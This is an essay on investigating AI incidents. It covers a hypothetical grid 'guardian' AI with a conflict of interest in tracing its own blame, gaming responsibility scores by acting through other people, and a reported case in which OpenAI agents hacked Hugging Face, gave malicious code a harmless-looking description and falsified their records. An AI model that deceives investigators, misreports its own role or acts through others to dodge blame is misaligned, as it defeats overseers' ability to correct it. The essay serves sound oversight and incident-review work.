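When the evidence allows any probability from 0.12 to 0.54, whoever picks the figure largely decides whether the guardian AI is blamed. The guardian is in some ways the best candidate to carry out the trace, because it has the action log and knowledge of the grid, and can read months of entries faster than a human team. But its own actions are under investigation, and how much power it keeps depends on the result.

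This conflict of interest exists even if the guardian has no desire for power. Suppose the operators retrain or replace any guardian whose reports show that it caused a danger. After a few rounds, the remaining guardians will tend to be those whose reports cleared them, though some may have caused as much harm as the ones they outlasted.

A guardian could also clear itself without recording anything false. In the grid example, it would have to make several choices on which reasonable people could differ:

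| What the guardian decides | A choice that favours it | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trace starts | At the threat it detected just before the seizure | Earlier log entries about the same group |
| Why the first group attacked | The group had already decided to (A = 1) | The group's messages |
| What to compare the seizure with | The usual response, which would have angered the group just as much | The other options open to the guardian |
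| How likely it is that a second group was ready | 0.8 | Intelligence that did not come through the guardian |

The company that built the guardian has much the same interest in the result. Outsiders may not be neutral either, since a rival company, or an agency that wants the guardian shut down, would gain from the opposite finding.

### Rewarding a low responsibility score

Training the guardian to keep its responsibility score for harm low may not remove the conflict, because an agent can lower some such scores by changing what it would otherwise have done. It can also lower them by acting through other people, if the scoring method doesn't count responsibility beyond those people's decisions. Courts often stop there too.

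*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) examines what happens when designers try to protect "delicate" parts of the world by leaving some of an action's effects out of an AI system's score. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the system gains nothing by changing it.

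In their first example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate the score as if the person were still on the path. The short way then achieves nothing, so the agent goes the long way. It will still use the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident.

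Farquhar and colleagues' second example shows the limits of the method. A simulated recommendation system chooses articles for users, who become more interested in the topics it shows them. Leaving the users' preferences out of the score slowed the change in those preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. They conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

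They did not study guardians or responsibility scores, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a guardian can stop an intrusion, which is worth 10 points, in three ways:

- It can seize the hackers' servers, and the hackers retaliate with an attack that costs 12.
- It can publish the servers' addresses so that vigilantes wreck them. The vigilantes also damage a hospital's computers, which costs 8.
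- It can repair the flaw that the hackers are using, at a cost of 3 in lost service.

| What the score counts | Seize | Publish | Repair | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect | −2 | 2 | 7 | Repair |
| Every benefit, but no harm that passes through other people's decisions | 10 | 10 | 7 | Seize or publish |
| No effects of any kind that pass through other people's decisions | 10 | 0 | 7 | Seize |

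The second row shows the result if the operators reward low responsibility but measure it only as far as other people's decisions. The guardian keeps the credit for what the vigilantes achieve and escapes the blame for the hospital. The third row shows a path-specific objective, which also removes the credit, so the guardian gains nothing by using vigilantes. But the seizure now scores highest, because its benefit is direct and the retaliation is an uncounted side effect. Hackers who retaliate are not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

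Counting every effect gives the right answer here only because the example states how much harm retaliation would do. With a real group of hackers, someone would have to estimate that harm. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single step, path-specific effects generally can't be worked out from experiments without further assumptions. Either kind of score would therefore depend on someone's causal model, and if the guardian builds that model, it again has a conflict of interest.

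### Three investigators at OpenAI

After OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it invited in outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth, by their estimate, about $400,000.

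OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts did come from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The review did not cover the agents' activity in May, their later break-in to OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Outsiders therefore examined the middle of the causal chain and had only OpenAI's account of how it began.

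Within those limits, the investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Semafor compares the amount of text in the transcripts to roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The repeat visits gave the investigators many more transcripts. At first OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A guardian's auditors could use the same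 check, which doesn't rely on the suspect's assurance that the records are complete. The check is weaker when both sets of records come from the suspect, as they did here. Some of the agents had also falsified parts of their own records, and the investigators could not rule out cases they had missed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could open the report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it, and they wrote that it had not. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but that is better than having to trust OpenAI.

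### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

Wijk and colleagues warn at length about relying on analysis agents. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, said the first might have *overstated* the problem,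 because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no clear sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They expect that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They say that without AI, the work would have been impossible in the time available.

If a guardian's log is as large, its operators will face the same choice. The worst option would be to have another copy of the guardian read it, because a copy is likely to share whatever misjudgement led to the seizure. A model from a different developer would be better, though it could still accept the guardian's reasons too readily. The operators could test for this by planting a few known errors in a sample of the log and counting how many the model reports.

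### Criticism of the terms

The investigators posted their findings on LessWrong, a discussion forum, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and several commenters objected to the terms of the investigation. They thought the team was too small, the period was too short, and the investigators should not have had to use a model that was involved while lacking access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. One wrote that OpenAI's editorial control meant nobody should call the report independent "in any sense", and wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents in the United States. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn once they realised the planning might have started before the records they could see.

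Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first set of data proved inadequate, and that the result was much better than the company's own account alone. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent and stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

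That admission supports the critics' main point better than the redactions do. An investigator who needs the suspect's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, even if the suspect removes nothing from the report. Still, "in any sense" goes too far, because the team reported conduct embarrassing to OpenAI, corrected a widely reported account of the agents' motive, and listed what it was not allowed to examine.

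OpenAI said in July that it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). When a US congressman asked about several incidents, the company cited the METR and Redwood assessment and its own publications in its reply of 31 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. There are reasons to withhold raw logs, since publishing them could expose security flaws and private data. But the outside assessment covered 18 days of one incident, so it can't answer questions about the others.

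None of this review was required. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

### What an independent investigator needs

METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation shortly before the team began work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, these investigations. They would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to particular parts of training if possible, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would work. METR accepts that this could take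 weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

| What METR proposes | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
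| Searches of the training data, and experiments that leave some of it out | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution, but it prevented investigators from rerunning the model's decisions with one condition changed. Operators who shut down a guardian after an incident should keep a secure copy that investigators can run under supervision.

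Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list in more detail what developers should keep. They want logs of every component's inputs and outputs, including those of the filters and software around the model. They also want a record of what changed in each new version, and details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. An incident report would include the less sensitive parts, and investigators could ask for the rest. They might examine the most sensitive material, such as the model itself, on the developer's premises.

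Much of this may be gone by the time anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic, another AI developer, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. They recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, and a guardian would surely qualify. They also note that developers have poor incentives to share what they find, while regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it.

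Their framework doesn't fully cover guardians. It covers causes in the system's design, in its circumstances, and in errors that stop an agent from performing its task properly. A guardian that seizes the right servers, as instructed, may provoke an attack without making any such error. The evidence of provocation is in the hackers' messages, which the developer never had. An independent investigator would therefore need help from the police or from companies that host the hackers' accounts, as well as access to the guardian.

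### Who should bear the doubt?

Even a well-equipped investigator will often fail to reach a firm answer, and the operators will still have to decide what to do. If they wrongly blame the guardian, they may restrict a system that was working and pay less attention to the people who planned the attack. Attackers might also learn that they can get a guardian restricted by making their attacks look like retaliation. If the operators wrongly clear the guardian, its next seizure may provoke another attack, which then becomes an argument for more seizures.

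The right standard of proof depends on what the operators are considering. A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that seizures are provoking attacks, is greater than its cost. Suppose a repeat of the attack would cost 10, and any of these restrictions would prevent it if the guardian was the cause:

| Restriction | Cost | Worth imposing if the probability is above |
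|---|---|---|
| A human approves each seizure | 1 | 0.1 |
| The guardian stops seizing servers | 5 | 0.5 |
| The operators switch the guardian off | 30 | Never, on the evidence of this attack alone |

In the earlier calculation, the seizure's probability of necessity was between 0.2 and 0.9. If the operators use that range as a guide to future seizures, they should require human approval whatever the true figure is, and they need better evidence only to decide whether to ban seizures. The range may be too low, because next time there may be no second group.

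The doubt should count against the guardian in decisions that expand its powers, because its operators may find a mistaken expansion hard to reverse. But a person facing punishment, such as the contractor who forgot to change the password, should not have to prove his innocence just because the guardian's log is incomplete.

A missing record should count against the guardian or its operators if they controlled it and had a duty to keep it, since otherwise they would gain by losing it. American courts can take a similar approach when one side in a case destroys evidence. The rule should not apply to records the guardian never had, such as the hackers' messages, or to logs that intruders deleted to make the guardian look guilty. A tamper-evident copy held by an outside party would help show when intruders had done this. If the log is missing and nobody can tell why, the investigator should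 be free to report that the origin is unknown.

### Dangers that never happened

A trace starts from a danger that somebody reported, and an attack that the guardian quietly prevented may leave nothing to report. Operators who judge the guardian by adding up the results of many traces may therefore overlook the attacks it prevented.

In a hypothetical case, two guardians protect different grids. Each grid is attacked ten times in a year, and perfect traces show that its guardian provoked six of the attacks and that the other four would have happened anyway.

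| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that would have happened with no guardian | 50 | 5 |
| Of these, attacks the guardian prevented | 46 | 1 |
| Attacks the guardian provoked | 6 | 6 |
| Attacks that happened | 10 | 10 |

The first guardian reduced the number of attacks by 40 and the second increased it by five, yet their traces are identical. In both cases the operators have good reason to find out which actions provoked the six attacks and to stop taking them. To decide whether to keep the guardian, they would need to estimate the first row, perhaps by comparing the grid with similar grids without one.
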